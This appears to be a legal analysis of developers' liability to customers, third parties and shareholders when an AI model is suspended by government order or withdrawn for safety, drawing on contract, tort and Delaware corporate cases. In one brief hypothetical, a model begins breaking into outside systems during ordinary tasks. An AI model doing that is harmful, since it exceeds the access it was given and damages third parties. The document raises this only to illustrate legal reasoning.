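Suppose an agency warns a developer for two months about a weakness in its model's safeguards. The developer could fix it for $2 million but refuses because it considers the agency's demand unlawful. The agency then orders the model offline. A customer with a $12 million contract could cite *Nissho-Iwai* to argue that the developer should have fixed the weakness and challenged the agency afterwards. The developer would have a stronger defense if the fix had made the model useless for ordinary coding.

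Anthropic had much less opportunity to prevent the June order. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release. The model returned with an extra safety filter, and customers could argue that Anthropic might have added it earlier. But they would find it hard to prove fault, because Anthropic had only a few hours between the government's first contact that day and the order.

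It is less certain how fault affects the defense under California's section 1511. In *Hermosa Beach Stop v. City of Hermosa* (2001), the California Court of Appeal noted that a party traditionally cannot plead impossibility if its own act created the legal barrier, but declined to decide how the defense applied in that case. A developer that had provoked an order could still try to rely on the statute's literal words.

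### Orders that cover only some users

Anthropic's excuse is as good against customers whom the June directive barred as it would be under a full order. To be excused for cutting off an American company with only American staff, Anthropic would have to show that it could not reasonably obey the directive while still serving that company.

In *Whitman v. Anglum* (1918), the Supreme Court of Connecticut refused to excuse a milk seller whose farm was quarantined. He had promised daily deliveries, to be collected at his premises, and the quarantine then made it illegal for him to leave the farm or take anything off it. The court did not excuse him because the quarantine did not make it illegal for him to arrange for someone else to deliver milk, and he had not promised that the milk would come from his own farm.

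*Harriscom Svenska, AB v. Harris Corp.* (1993) is more favorable to developers. A manufacturer sold military radios in Iran through a Swedish distributor. In December 1985, US customs officers detained a shipment of parts, and the government began to consider much stricter export controls on the radio. After months of negotiation, the manufacturer agreed to "voluntarily withdraw" from the Iranian market, and the government let it fill only three of the distributor's eight outstanding orders. The distributor sued, arguing that the manufacturer had chosen to withdraw. The Second Circuit excused the manufacturer despite the word "voluntarily", calling a government determined to stop such exports "an irresistible force".

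*Harriscom* would help a developer that withdrew a model under heavy government pressure before any formal ban. Force majeure may therefore protect the developer where a suspension clause that requires a legal prohibition does not. But in *Harriscom* the government wanted to stop the sales that the manufacturer gave up. The June directive was not aimed at American citizens, so Anthropic's position toward them is closer to the milk seller's and depends on whether Anthropic had a practical alternative.

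On the evening of June 12, Anthropic probably had no alternative to a full shutdown, since it could not check users' nationality in real time. The directive also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models, so even a service only for Americans would have needed eligible staff to run it. In *Thought for the week*, Brian Hengesbaugh of the law firm Baker McKenzie cited the possible consequences of violating the order as another reason for caution.

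The argument that the shutdown was necessary weakens over 19 days. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers from giving access to people whom US export law excludes, and require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use. Anthropic could have asked businesses to certify that only eligible staff would use Fable 5, and reopened the model to those that did. A defense contractor that employs only US citizens and already keeps nationality records could have certified this in a day. Anthropic would reply that a customer's mistake could still expose it to penalties, because US export rules allow civil penalties without proof of intent.

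Mythos 5 returned to some US organizations on June 26, which suggests that selective access was workable within two weeks, at least for a small group, though it required the government's consent. An arbitrator might excuse the first week for every customer but want a specific explanation for each later week in which Anthropic denied access to a customer it could easily check. By analogy, the Uniform Commercial Code requires a seller of goods that can still deliver part of its supply to divide it fairly among its customers rather than stop all deliveries.

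Chamberlain Hrdlicka's commentary traces the full shutdown to Anthropic's earlier decision not to collect users' nationality, which it made to protect privacy. It would be harsh to call this a lack of diligence in June 2026, because the government had never used export controls in this way before. After that, a developer that still could not separate eligible users from the rest would find it harder to argue that a full shutdown was unavoidable. It could prepare without collecting everyone's passport details, for instance by letting businesses register eligible staff in advance.

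### Shutdowns the developer chooses

A voluntary shutdown is the hardest to excuse, because the developer made the model, released it and chose to switch it off. California's test is whether the developer could have prevented the event by taking reasonable steps. If the developer knew at release that the model gave usable help with making a pathogen, it could have delayed the release, so neither force majeure nor impracticability is likely to excuse the shutdown. It has a better case if it tested the model carefully and discovered the danger only months later.

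The developer's chances of being excused may then depend on whether the arbitrator considers control or fault. The developer controls its model in almost every sense, which counts against it under a clause like Anthropic's. Under Section 261 of the Restatement, the test is whether the event happened without the party's fault, which can include negligence according to a comment on the section. A developer that was not negligent could therefore be excused even though it created the product.

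A developer's best argument comes from the same comment, under which performance may be impracticable if it would create a risk of injury to the parties or outsiders, or to their property, that is disproportionate to the benefit of performing. A customer's interest in faster insurance claims is small next to a serious risk of a pandemic. The argument is weaker if competitors sell models with the same dangerous ability, because withdrawing one model may hardly reduce the risk.

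The developer would still have to show that both sides had assumed the danger would not arise. Developers' own warnings make this difficult. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that people would probably someday find universal jailbreaks, methods that very broadly defeat a model's safeguards. If someone found one and Anthropic withdrew the model, a customer could cite that prediction against the company. Courts also hesitate to excuse a party from a risk it expressly accepted, according to a LexisNexis guide to commercial leases. A developer that sold a year of guaranteed access to one model version would have to explain why its guarantee did not cover problems with that version.

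A 1917 shipping case, *The Kronprinzessin Cecilie*, supports acting before a danger arrives. Banks sued for breach of contract when a German steamship turned back with gold they had shipped from New York to Plymouth and Cherbourg, and the U.S. Supreme Court excused the ship. It had left New York on July 28, 1914. On the night of July 31, about 1,070 nautical miles from Plymouth, its master turned back after the owners sent a message that war had broken out with England, France and Russia, which was not yet true. The ship would probably have reached Plymouth around midnight on August 2, and Britain and Germany were not at war until late on August 4.

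The only relevant exception in the contract was for "arrest and restraint of princes, rulers or people", and nobody had arrested the ship. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority over two dissents, found that the contract also contained an implied exception, because no sensible shipper would have expected the master to deliver the gold if that meant being captured. Holmes reasoned that if the master could refuse to sail into capture, he could also take reasonable precautions against it. He declined to fault the master based on "nice calculations" that he might have delivered the gold with a few hours to spare.

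The case fits a developer that expects an order. If Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 when officials first contacted it on June 12, hours before the letter arrived, it could have argued that it had anticipated the order, as the master had anticipated the war.

The precedent gives a developer less support when the danger comes from the model itself, because the shipping company had not started the war. Holmes also relied on the fact that the master's prediction came true. A developer that prevents a disaster by withdrawing its model cannot show that its prediction would have come true, so it would need good evidence from the time of the decision, such as test results that outside experts had reproduced.

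The closest case to a voluntary safety shutdown is probably the Supreme Court of Connecticut's *Hanford v. Connecticut Fair Ass'n* (1918). A fair in Hartford had agreed to pay promoters $600 to run a baby show in September 1916, but canceled it because of a polio epidemic, although no official had banned the show. The majority held that courts would not award damages for failing to perform a contract if performance would endanger public health. It also found an implied term that neither side expected the show to go ahead in those conditions.

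The first of these grounds is useful to an AI developer because it depends on the danger to the public, not on who controlled the cause. One difficulty is that the court ruled before hearing evidence, so it assumed that the show would be highly dangerous, and it noted that the promoters could have answered by alleging effective precautions. An AI customer would likewise ask why a better filter, or access limited to vetted businesses, would not have been enough. Another difficulty is that the court distinguished the baby show from the work of schoolteachers, who had claimed their salaries when epidemics closed their schools, because gathering babies was the whole purpose of the show, whereas teaching is not dangerous in itself.

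A bank that uses a model to summarize loan files would compare itself to the teachers. If the danger comes from criminals' prompts, the developer may be able to block the criminals and keep serving the bank. If the model has begun to break into outside systems during ordinary tasks, the bank's own use is dangerous, and the baby show is the better comparison.

Two of the five judges in *Hanford* dissented. Justice Beach argued that Connecticut had health officials with the power to ban dangerous gatherings, and that they should decide in advance, rather than a jury afterward. A developer could try to meet this objection by asking an agency to order the shutdown. An order would give the developer a much stronger excuse, although customers might argue that it had caused the order by asking for it.

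### What the customer keeps after an excuse

A successful excuse protects the developer from damages, but the developer may still have to refund money for service it never supplied. Under section 1514 of the California Civil Code, a party whose performance is excused is entitled to a share of the price proportionate to the benefit the other side received. The hypothetical insurance company that lost 19 days of service could use this rule to claim its prorated refund, even though neither developer's standard contract promises one.

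The contract can change that result. In *The Gracie D. Chambers* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court excused a carrier that could not sail because the government refused to clear sailing vessels for the war zone. The court also let the carrier keep the freight charge, because the contract allowed it to keep prepaid freight in any event. OpenAI could make the same argument because its fees are non-refundable. Anthropic could point to its disclaimer of liability for suspensions, but that disclaimer covers losses a customer suffers because of a suspension, and a customer could argue that it does not cover the return of an unearned fee.

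When a temporary event excuses a shutdown, it normally suspends the developer's duty without ending the contract. The customer may generally leave once the interruption has lasted long enough to defeat the main purpose of the deal. Since nobody can say in advance how many days that takes, Sergei Tokmakov, a California lawyer, recommended in a July 2026 broadcast for Terms.Law that customers write a limit into the contract. After that many days without service, whatever the cause, the customer could leave and receive a prorated refund. The customer would get no service credits for a government-ordered outage, but those days would still count toward the limit.

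A software firm that builds on the model may need to be excused from its contracts with its own clients, and the developer's excuse does not automatically cover it. If the firm promised clients a product that runs on Fable 5, an order against Fable 5 could excuse it. If it promised only to summarize their documents, it is in the same position as the Connecticut milk seller, who had to find his milk elsewhere.

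## Can customers or the public recover more than the contract allows?

A contract can exclude most of a customer's loss even if the customer proves a breach. The hypothetical insurance company that lost $5 million in profit over 19 days could claim $800,000 from OpenAI, and less from Anthropic. To recover the $5 million, it would have to show that the developer either behaved badly enough to lose the contract's protection or broke a duty that exists apart from the contract. The insurer's policyholders never signed the contract, so its cap does not bind them, but they would have to show that the developer owed them a duty.

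### Is a deliberate shutdown willful misconduct?

OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts its limits on damages in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. Every voluntary shutdown is willful in the everyday sense of being deliberate. If that were enough to make it willful misconduct, the limits would protect OpenAI when a model failed by accident but not when OpenAI withdrew one for safety.

New York's highest court rejected that reading of a similar clause in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994). Noble Lowndes had agreed to supply and customize claims-processing software for an insurer. The customization cost more than expected, so Noble Lowndes demanded extra money and withdrew when the insurer refused, according to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The Public Policy Exception To The Enforceability Of Damage Waiver Clauses*. The contract excluded consequential damages except those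 caused by intentional misrepresentations, willful acts or gross negligence.

The court held that "willful" meant "truly culpable, harmful conduct", not "merely intentional nonperformance". As in the roller-rink case, it relied partly on the neighboring words. The New York Appellate Digest explains that misrepresentation and gross negligence are both forms of wrongdoing, so "willful acts" had to be something similar. Noble Lowndes had broken the contract to protect its own finances. It would have lost the exclusion only if it had intended to harm the insurer by breaking the contract.

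A New York appeals court later used the same test for a contract that capped liability at $5 million for some breaches and $10 million for others. The Commercial Division Blog quotes the court's conclusion that the caps applied because the injured company had not shown a willful or grossly negligent breach.

A developer that withdraws a model in good faith to protect the public has a better case than Noble Lowndes, which wanted more money. Customers would reply that the developer knew the shutdown would hurt them, but that is probably not enough, because Noble Lowndes must also have known that an insurer would suffer without its software. An arbitrator applying California law would not have to follow the New York decision, though it is a natural one to cite.

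The developer's position is weaker if safety is a pretext. Suppose a developer sells a coding model to a startup and also runs a competing coding product. It tells the startup that the model is too dangerous to offer but keeps using the model in its own product, and its internal messages discuss winning over the startup's clients. That could well be willful misconduct. A developer that also withdrew the model from its own products would have good evidence that it was not trying to harm a competitor.

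*Gross negligence* means an extreme lack of care. In a shutdown, a claim of gross negligence would most likely be about how the developer made the decision. A customer would have an arguable case if an engineer disabled a model for every customer because of an automated alert, without opening the report, and the report was about a test account. Acting quickly on a plausible warning would be ordinary negligence at worst.

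A customer might instead argue that the developer was grossly negligent when it released the model. For example, the developer might have skipped tests that would have revealed the danger, then had to withdraw the model a month later. But a careful developer might never have released that model, in which case the customer would not have earned the profits it is claiming either. The customer has a better claim to the money it spent adapting its software, which it would not have spent if the developer had done the tests.

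### California's limits on liability caps

Anthropic's contract has no exception for misconduct, but California law provides one. Section 1668 of the Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for "willful injury to the person or property of another", or for breaking the law. The California Supreme Court also held, in a 2007 case against the city of Santa Barbara, that a contract generally cannot release a party from liability for gross negligence.

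*New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (2025) decided whether section 1668 also applies to a clause that only limits damages. VanLaw made a barbecue sauce that New England Country Foods sold to Trader Joe's. VanLaw's contract with New England excluded lost profits and capped other damages at 24 months' revenue from the product. According to New England, VanLaw secretly promised Trader Joe's that it would copy the sauce and supply it directly. Trader Joe's dropped New England, but VanLaw could not reproduce the sauce, and Trader Joe's stopped selling it.

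New England sought $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages, and a federal court dismissed the case because of the contract's limits on damages. The California Supreme Court, answering a question from the federal appeals court, held unanimously that parties cannot limit damages for willful injury, even in a clause negotiated between businesses. It assumed, without deciding, that New England's claims of interference with its business were claims of willful injury.

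The same opinion makes it hard for a customer to use section 1668 against a safety shutdown. The court added that the section does not stop parties from limiting liability for a "pure" breach of contract, even an intentional one. The company's motive for the breach generally does not affect contract damages. To escape the limits, the customer must show that the developer violated a separate legal duty and caused harm beyond that of the broken promise. Profits lost because a promised model was unavailable do not meet this test, because they result from the broken promise itself.

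OpenAI's customers are better placed than Anthropic's because OpenAI's contract includes an exception for gross negligence and willful misconduct, which a customer can try to apply to the breach of contract itself. Anthropic's customers have only the exceptions that California law imposes, and these generally help only if the customer has a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract.

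Fraud is the most plausible basis for recovering more than the contract allows. Suppose a developer decides in March to retire a model in May, and in April sells a one-year commitment to it without mentioning the decision. The buyer could argue that the developer deceived it into signing. Liu cites a 1966 California case in which a company sold tomato seed as early-maturing although it knew that late-maturing seed was mixed in. The growers lost half a field, and a clause limiting damages to the price of the seed did not protect the company. A developer that sincerely expected to keep its model running and later discovered a danger has not committed fraud, but if it keeps selling long commitments after the discovery, its conduct becomes more like the seed company's.

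Section 1668 also covers violations of law, including negligent ones. A week after the barbecue sauce decision, the same court ruled in a cyclist's suit against the city of Oakland that "violation of law" does not include breaches of duties that judges developed through the common law, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. The cyclist could rely on section 1668 because he alleged that the city had breached a specific statutory duty. A business customer would struggle to find a statute that requires a developer to keep offering a model.

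If the claim is only for breach of contract, the customer can still argue that the clause is *unconscionable*, meaning so one-sided that a court should not enforce it. This argument seldom helps a company with its own lawyers. In a 2012 case that Liu discusses, a California appeals court upheld an exclusion of lost profits in a contract to test food-disinfection equipment. New York judges are no more sympathetic to commercial parties. Farrell Fritz's *When Does Intentional Wrongdoing Render a “Limitation of Liability” Clause Unenforceable?* quotes the statement in *Noble Lowndes* that such parties must "lie on the bed they made".

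### People who have no contract with the developer

A clinic might use a model to sort messages from its patients, and a tutor might earn a living through an app that runs on one. Neither the patients nor the tutor has a contract with the developer. If they sued, they would probably claim negligence, and their first obstacle would be the *economic loss rule*. This rule generally prevents people from recovering in negligence for financial losses that do not result from an injury to them or damage to their property.

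The California Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A storage well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, had leaked natural gas for almost four months from October 2015, and local businesses lost customers when thousands of residents temporarily moved away. The businesses sued the gas company. The court held that they could not recover those losses, even if the company had been careless and the losses were foreseeable. If a shop could sue for its lost sales, its suppliers could try to sue for theirs, and the court saw no workable way to decide where liability should stop.

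A widely used model would raise the same problem on a larger scale. If the tutor could sue the developer, so could anyone who earned less because a product stopped working. The tutor can still bring a claim against the company that runs the app, if its terms allow this.

The rule has an exception for a special relationship between the parties. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a county hired a contractor to renovate a restaurant's premises at an airport, and the contractor took too long. The restaurant could sue for lost profits even though it had not hired the contractor, because the work was meant to benefit that particular business. A developer that sells general access to a model has no such connection with the tutor. It might have one with a clinic if a hospital group had hired it to build a system specifically for that clinic.

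The economic loss rule does not apply if someone is physically hurt. Suppose a shutdown stops the clinic's software from flagging urgent messages, a message about chest pain goes unread for nine hours, and the patient suffers heart damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. The patient could claim medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain, and the developer could not rely on a liability cap the patient never agreed to.

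The patient would still have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused the injury. The developer would blame the clinic, which chose to rely on one model and should have had somebody checking the inbox. It would also argue that it had only stopped providing a service. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), New York's highest court accepted a similar defense. During the 1977 New York City blackout, a 77-year-old tenant fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. The court held that the electricity company owed him no duty there, because the landlord was its customer for the common areas. The court wanted to keep liability for a citywide blackout manageable.

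California courts give more weight to whether an injury was foreseeable, so a patient might have a better chance of recovering there. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the developer could safely have given notice. If the developer knew that clinics used the model, and it could have waited a day without much risk, shutting the model down without notice would be hard to defend. An immediate shutdown would probably be reasonable if the model was already helping someone make a pathogen, even though it endangered some patients.

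### Power cuts to prevent wildfires

*Gantner v. PG&E* is the large infrastructure case closest to a voluntary safety shutdown. In the fall of 2019, the California utility PG&E repeatedly cut off electricity during dry, windy weather to keep its power lines from starting wildfires. Anthony Gantner, a customer, filed a class action seeking up to $2.5 billion for losses such as spoiled food and interrupted business. He argued that the shutoffs were necessary only because PG&E had neglected its equipment for years.

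In November 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a state statute barred the suit. The statute prevents courts from interfering with the work of the California Public Utilities Commission, which supervises these power cuts, and the court concluded that awarding damages would interfere. It did not decide whether PG&E's terms of service, which let the company interrupt power for safety, would have protected it if its negligence had created the danger.

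The facts closely resemble a model shutdown. A customer could likewise accept that the developer was right to withdraw a dangerous model but claim that careless training or testing had made it dangerous. But PG&E won because a statute shields the decisions of its regulator, the commission, from lawsuits. AI developers have no equivalent regulator, so an arbitrator would have to answer the question that the court left open. The commission also limited PG&E's choice, because it could penalize the company for carrying out the cuts badly.

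### A failed software update

In July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights. Delta estimated its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, offset by $50 million in fuel savings, according to Stempel. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let part of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike go ahead. Press accounts differ on how much. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its suit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasized that the judge had thrown out the most serious allegations. Both reported that the gross negligence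 claim survived. A claim of computer trespass, which means interfering with someone's computers without permission, also survived.

Gross negligence matters because the contract caps liability. CrowdStrike expects Georgia law to limit any award to the "single-digit millions of dollars", at most about 2% of Delta's net loss. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update "without minimal testing" and without trying it on a few machines first, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

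The judge decided only that Delta could try to prove its claims. The parties were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike (2026) reported its results for the quarter ending April 30, 2026. In that quarter, the company spent $18.1 million, after insurance, on legal and other costs connected with the outage. That is more than CrowdStrike says it could owe Delta, though not all of it was for Delta's case. CrowdStrike had also offered to settle with some customers, for amounts it called immaterial and expected its insurers to cover in full.

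Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, which was an accident, a developer's withdrawal of a model is deliberate. It also takes place on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, whereas the CrowdStrike update disabled computers that belonged to Delta, so a trespass claim over a model shutdown would make little sense.

Delta's case is more relevant to what a developer does just after a shutdown, when it might automatically send customers' requests to a substitute model to keep their systems running. If the developer switched every customer at once without testing, and the substitute corrupted an insurer's claims records, the insurer could make much the same argument as Delta. The developer could reduce this risk by moving a few customers first, or by asking customers before rerouting their requests.

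Delta's slow recovery is part of the dispute. Other airlines resumed normal service sooner, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed outdated systems at Delta and its refusal of offers to help. An AI customer that had never tested a substitute model would face similar criticism and could lose part of its damages even if the developer had been grossly negligent.

Passengers also sued CrowdStrike, with which they had no contract. A federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025 because the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, according to a CrowdStrike press release (CrowdStrike, 2025). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). The next month, the passengers, who alleged stress and physical injuries, asked the full court to rehear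 the case, according to *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026). Because the dismissal depended on a statute about airlines, it would not help an AI developer against a clinic's patients. Passengers had more success against Delta. In May 2025, another federal judge let a proposed class action proceed over the airline's alleged refusal to give full refunds.

### Refunds for individual subscribers

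Individual subscribers have little to claim. Nineteen days of Anthropic's most expensive individual plan, at $200 a month, cost about $127, and 19 days of a $20 plan cost about $13. A subscriber who could still use other Claude models would have lost only part of that. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover $13, so it matters a great deal whether subscribers can sue as a group. If a million people on the $20 plan each recovered the full 19 days' fees, the developer would owe about $12.7 million.

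Anthropic's individual subscribers appear able to sue together in court. According to the complaint in *Kahn v. Anthropic* (2026), a class action over how much usage the Max plans provide, subscribers agreed to bring disputes before the state and federal courts in San Francisco. A judge would still have to decide whether their claims were similar enough to hear together. Anthropic's business terms require each company to arbitrate alone, even one paying $12 million a year, when an individual subscriber may pay $20 a month.

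OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms require arbitration and rule out class actions, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account. US courts generally enforce such terms. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that California could not invalidate the waiver that kept them from suing as a class. OpenAI's terms do promise advance notice and a refund for prepaid, unused services if the company discontinues them, but a subscriber who loses one model and keeps the rest of ChatGPT would find it hard to rely on that promise.

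Subscribers can also sue under consumer protection law. The plaintiff in *Kahn* alleges that the "20x" plan delivered only six to eight times the Pro plan's usage. Subscribers could make a similar claim over a shutdown if the developer had advertised a particular model to sell annual plans while privately doubting that it could keep the model available. Because such a claim rests on a statute, section 1668 could prevent the developer from limiting its liability by contract.

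That theory would fit the June 2026 suspension poorly, because nothing public suggests that Anthropic expected the order when it sold the plans. People who bought a plan to use Fable 5 could still argue that they did not get what they paid for. Those who accepted the refund Anthropic offered in June would have little left to claim.

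## Can shareholders sue over a shutdown, or over a failure to shut down?

Shareholders can lose a large part of their investment, compared with part of a monthly fee for a subscriber who loses a model. They have two main ways to sue. In a *derivative suit*, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually accusing its directors of mismanagement, and any money they win goes to the company. In a *securities suit*, investors sue for their own losses and must show that the company misled them. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, which makes both kinds of suit easier to bring against it.

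### When the board withdraws a model

Suppose a developer earns 60% of its revenue from one model. Its safety team estimates a one-in-ten chance that the model gives real help to people trying to make a pathogen, and two outside experts disagree about the evidence. The board withdraws the model, and the share price falls by a third. A year later, better tests show that the model was harmless.

A shareholder who sued the directors would first have to overcome the *business judgment rule*. Courts in Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith, and honestly believed their decision served the company. Unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption, the judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. Skadden's *Delaware court reaffirms deference to directors* (2026) describes this refusal to second-guess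 boards as the essence of the rule. The later tests would not help the shareholder, because a court looks at what the directors knew when they decided.

The shareholder could still challenge how the board reached its decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without seeing any study of the company's value. A board dealing with a dangerous model might also have only two hours. But the court stressed that Trans Union had faced no emergency, whereas credible evidence that a model helps people make pathogens would be an emergency.

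Delaware's legislature responded to that case in 1986 with section 102(b)(7) of the *General Corporation Law*, which lets a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, remove directors' personal liability for damages when they breach their duty of care. Nearly all large companies have adopted such a clause, so directors would usually owe no damages even for carelessly withdrawing a model. The clause cannot protect a director who is disloyal, acts in bad faith, knowingly breaks the law or takes an improper personal benefit. For example, a director who owned a large stake in a rival developer and pushed for the shutdown to help it could still have to pay.

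Officers, such as the chief executive, have less protection. The certificate can shield them from some shareholder claims, but not from claims brought by the company or on its behalf. This could matter in an emergency, when an officer might have to switch a model off before the board can meet. If the officer acted with gross negligence, the company could seek damages.

But the board normally decides whether the company sues. Shareholders must either ask the board to bring the claim or set out specific facts showing that most of the directors could not consider such a request impartially. Directors who approved a shutdown in good faith face little risk of liability, so a court would probably let them decide whether to sue and dismiss the shareholders' case.

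Directors who obey a government order are safer still. They may not knowingly make the company break the law, so a shareholder could hardly fault them for complying. They can choose whether to challenge the order in court, and the business judgment rule covers that choice. It would also cover a decision to cut off every customer under a partial order, as Anthropic did in June 2026, if the directors had considered the alternatives.

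### Extra protection for public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary company need to connect a shutdown to its shareholders' interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, ruled against the founders of Craigslist, who had tried to protect the website's public-service culture from a minority shareholder, eBay. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company cannot follow a policy that openly rejects maximizing the company's value for shareholders. The board of an ordinary AI developer could meet this standard by explaining that a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Its legal position would be weaker if it said that the shutdown would hurt shareholders even in the long run but was right for humanity.

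Anthropic's directors have more freedom because the company is a *public benefit corporation*. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic's certificates up to 2024 gave this benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Withdrawing a model that might help cause a pandemic easily fits this purpose.

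Section 365 also sets a low standard for the balancing decision. Directors satisfy their duties if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The board in the hypothetical case would meet this standard, because many sensible people would give up a profitable product to avoid a one-in-ten chance of helping someone make a pathogen. Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in such a decision, and in a shutdown it would normally give the director a reason to keep the model running.

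Before Anthropic listed its shares, few shareholders could have brought a suit about this balance. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares, which was about $19.3 billion when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. For a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Many pension funds own far more than that in a single large company. The listing therefore made it much easier for shareholders to start a suit against Anthropic's directors, but it did not make a suit easier to win.

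The same rules protect directors who decide against a shutdown. If the hypothetical board had studied the evidence and kept the model on sale, it would have been just as informed and disinterested, and a court would be unlikely to find that no sensible person could agree with its decision. Public benefit law lets a board put safety ahead of profit, but people harmed by the model could not sue the directors for neglecting the company's mission, because under section 365 directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit.

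In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object on several conditions, including that the directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. A shareholder would therefore have little basis to complain that the directors gave too little weight to profit when they withdrew a dangerous model. A director who kept such a model running to protect revenue would be breaking the condition.

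A safety committee of the Foundation can also require OpenAI to halt the release of a model, but it is less clear whether the committee can make OpenAI withdraw a model that customers already use. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. If OpenAI goes public, the $2 million threshold would apply to it as well.

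### When the board leaves a dangerous model running

Directors are more exposed to liability if they ignore a serious risk. In the 1996 *Caremark* decision, the Court of Chancery recognized that shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the company. The shareholders must show either that the board made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting risks, or that it had a system and consciously ignored what it learned. In both cases, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. Knowingly failing in this way is a form of bad faith, so the company's certificate of incorporation cannot excuse them from paying damages.

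*Caremark* claims rarely succeeded until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a suit over a listeria outbreak that killed three customers of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it, and no procedure that required managers to report on it. Managers received warnings that never reached the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold only food.

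The shareholder lawsuit over the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows how these rules apply to a best-selling product that its maker perhaps should have withdrawn. The judge was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she took the facts from the shareholders' complaint and the company documents it drew on (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*).

On October 29, 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that without a fix the existing fleet would have a fatal crash about every two to three years, and Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the board that the plane was safe, and warned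 a colleague not to let a change to the flight manual restrict deliveries.

The board first met about the crash on November 23, in a telephone call that Muilenburg described as optional. At its December meeting, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that included the crash. In February 2019, the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, killing 157 people. The board did not discuss grounding the plane until after the FAA grounded it on March 13.

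Zurn let the shareholders pursue the directors on both *Caremark* theories. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular reports on it, and it then ignored the warning from the first crash. Boeing answered that the plane had gone through extensive FAA certification. Zurn replied that meeting a regulator's requirements did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. AI developers should expect the same answer, so outside testing like Fable 5's before its release would not excuse a board that never asked about the results.

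The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to keep a board committee on aerospace safety and to give employees a better way to report concerns. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing committed $1.77 billion to compensate the airlines that had bought the plane, more than seven times what it recovered through the derivative suit.

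The airlines' $1.77 billion in compensation came from an agreement that resolved a criminal charge that Boeing had conspired to defraud the FAA about the plane's software, so it isn't a good measure of what withdrawing a product usually costs. A developer that discovered a danger, reported it and withdrew its model would not be in the same position. The compensation is a better guide to what could happen if a developer hid the danger from regulators until they took the model offline.

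A second Boeing case shows that monitoring safety helps protect a board from liability. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and shareholders again sued the directors. The board's new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with warnings from reports the board had received. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, finding that the reports described general manufacturing risks that managers were working on, and that many had nothing to do with the panel. If such reports were enough to create liability, boards would have a reason to ask for fewer of them.

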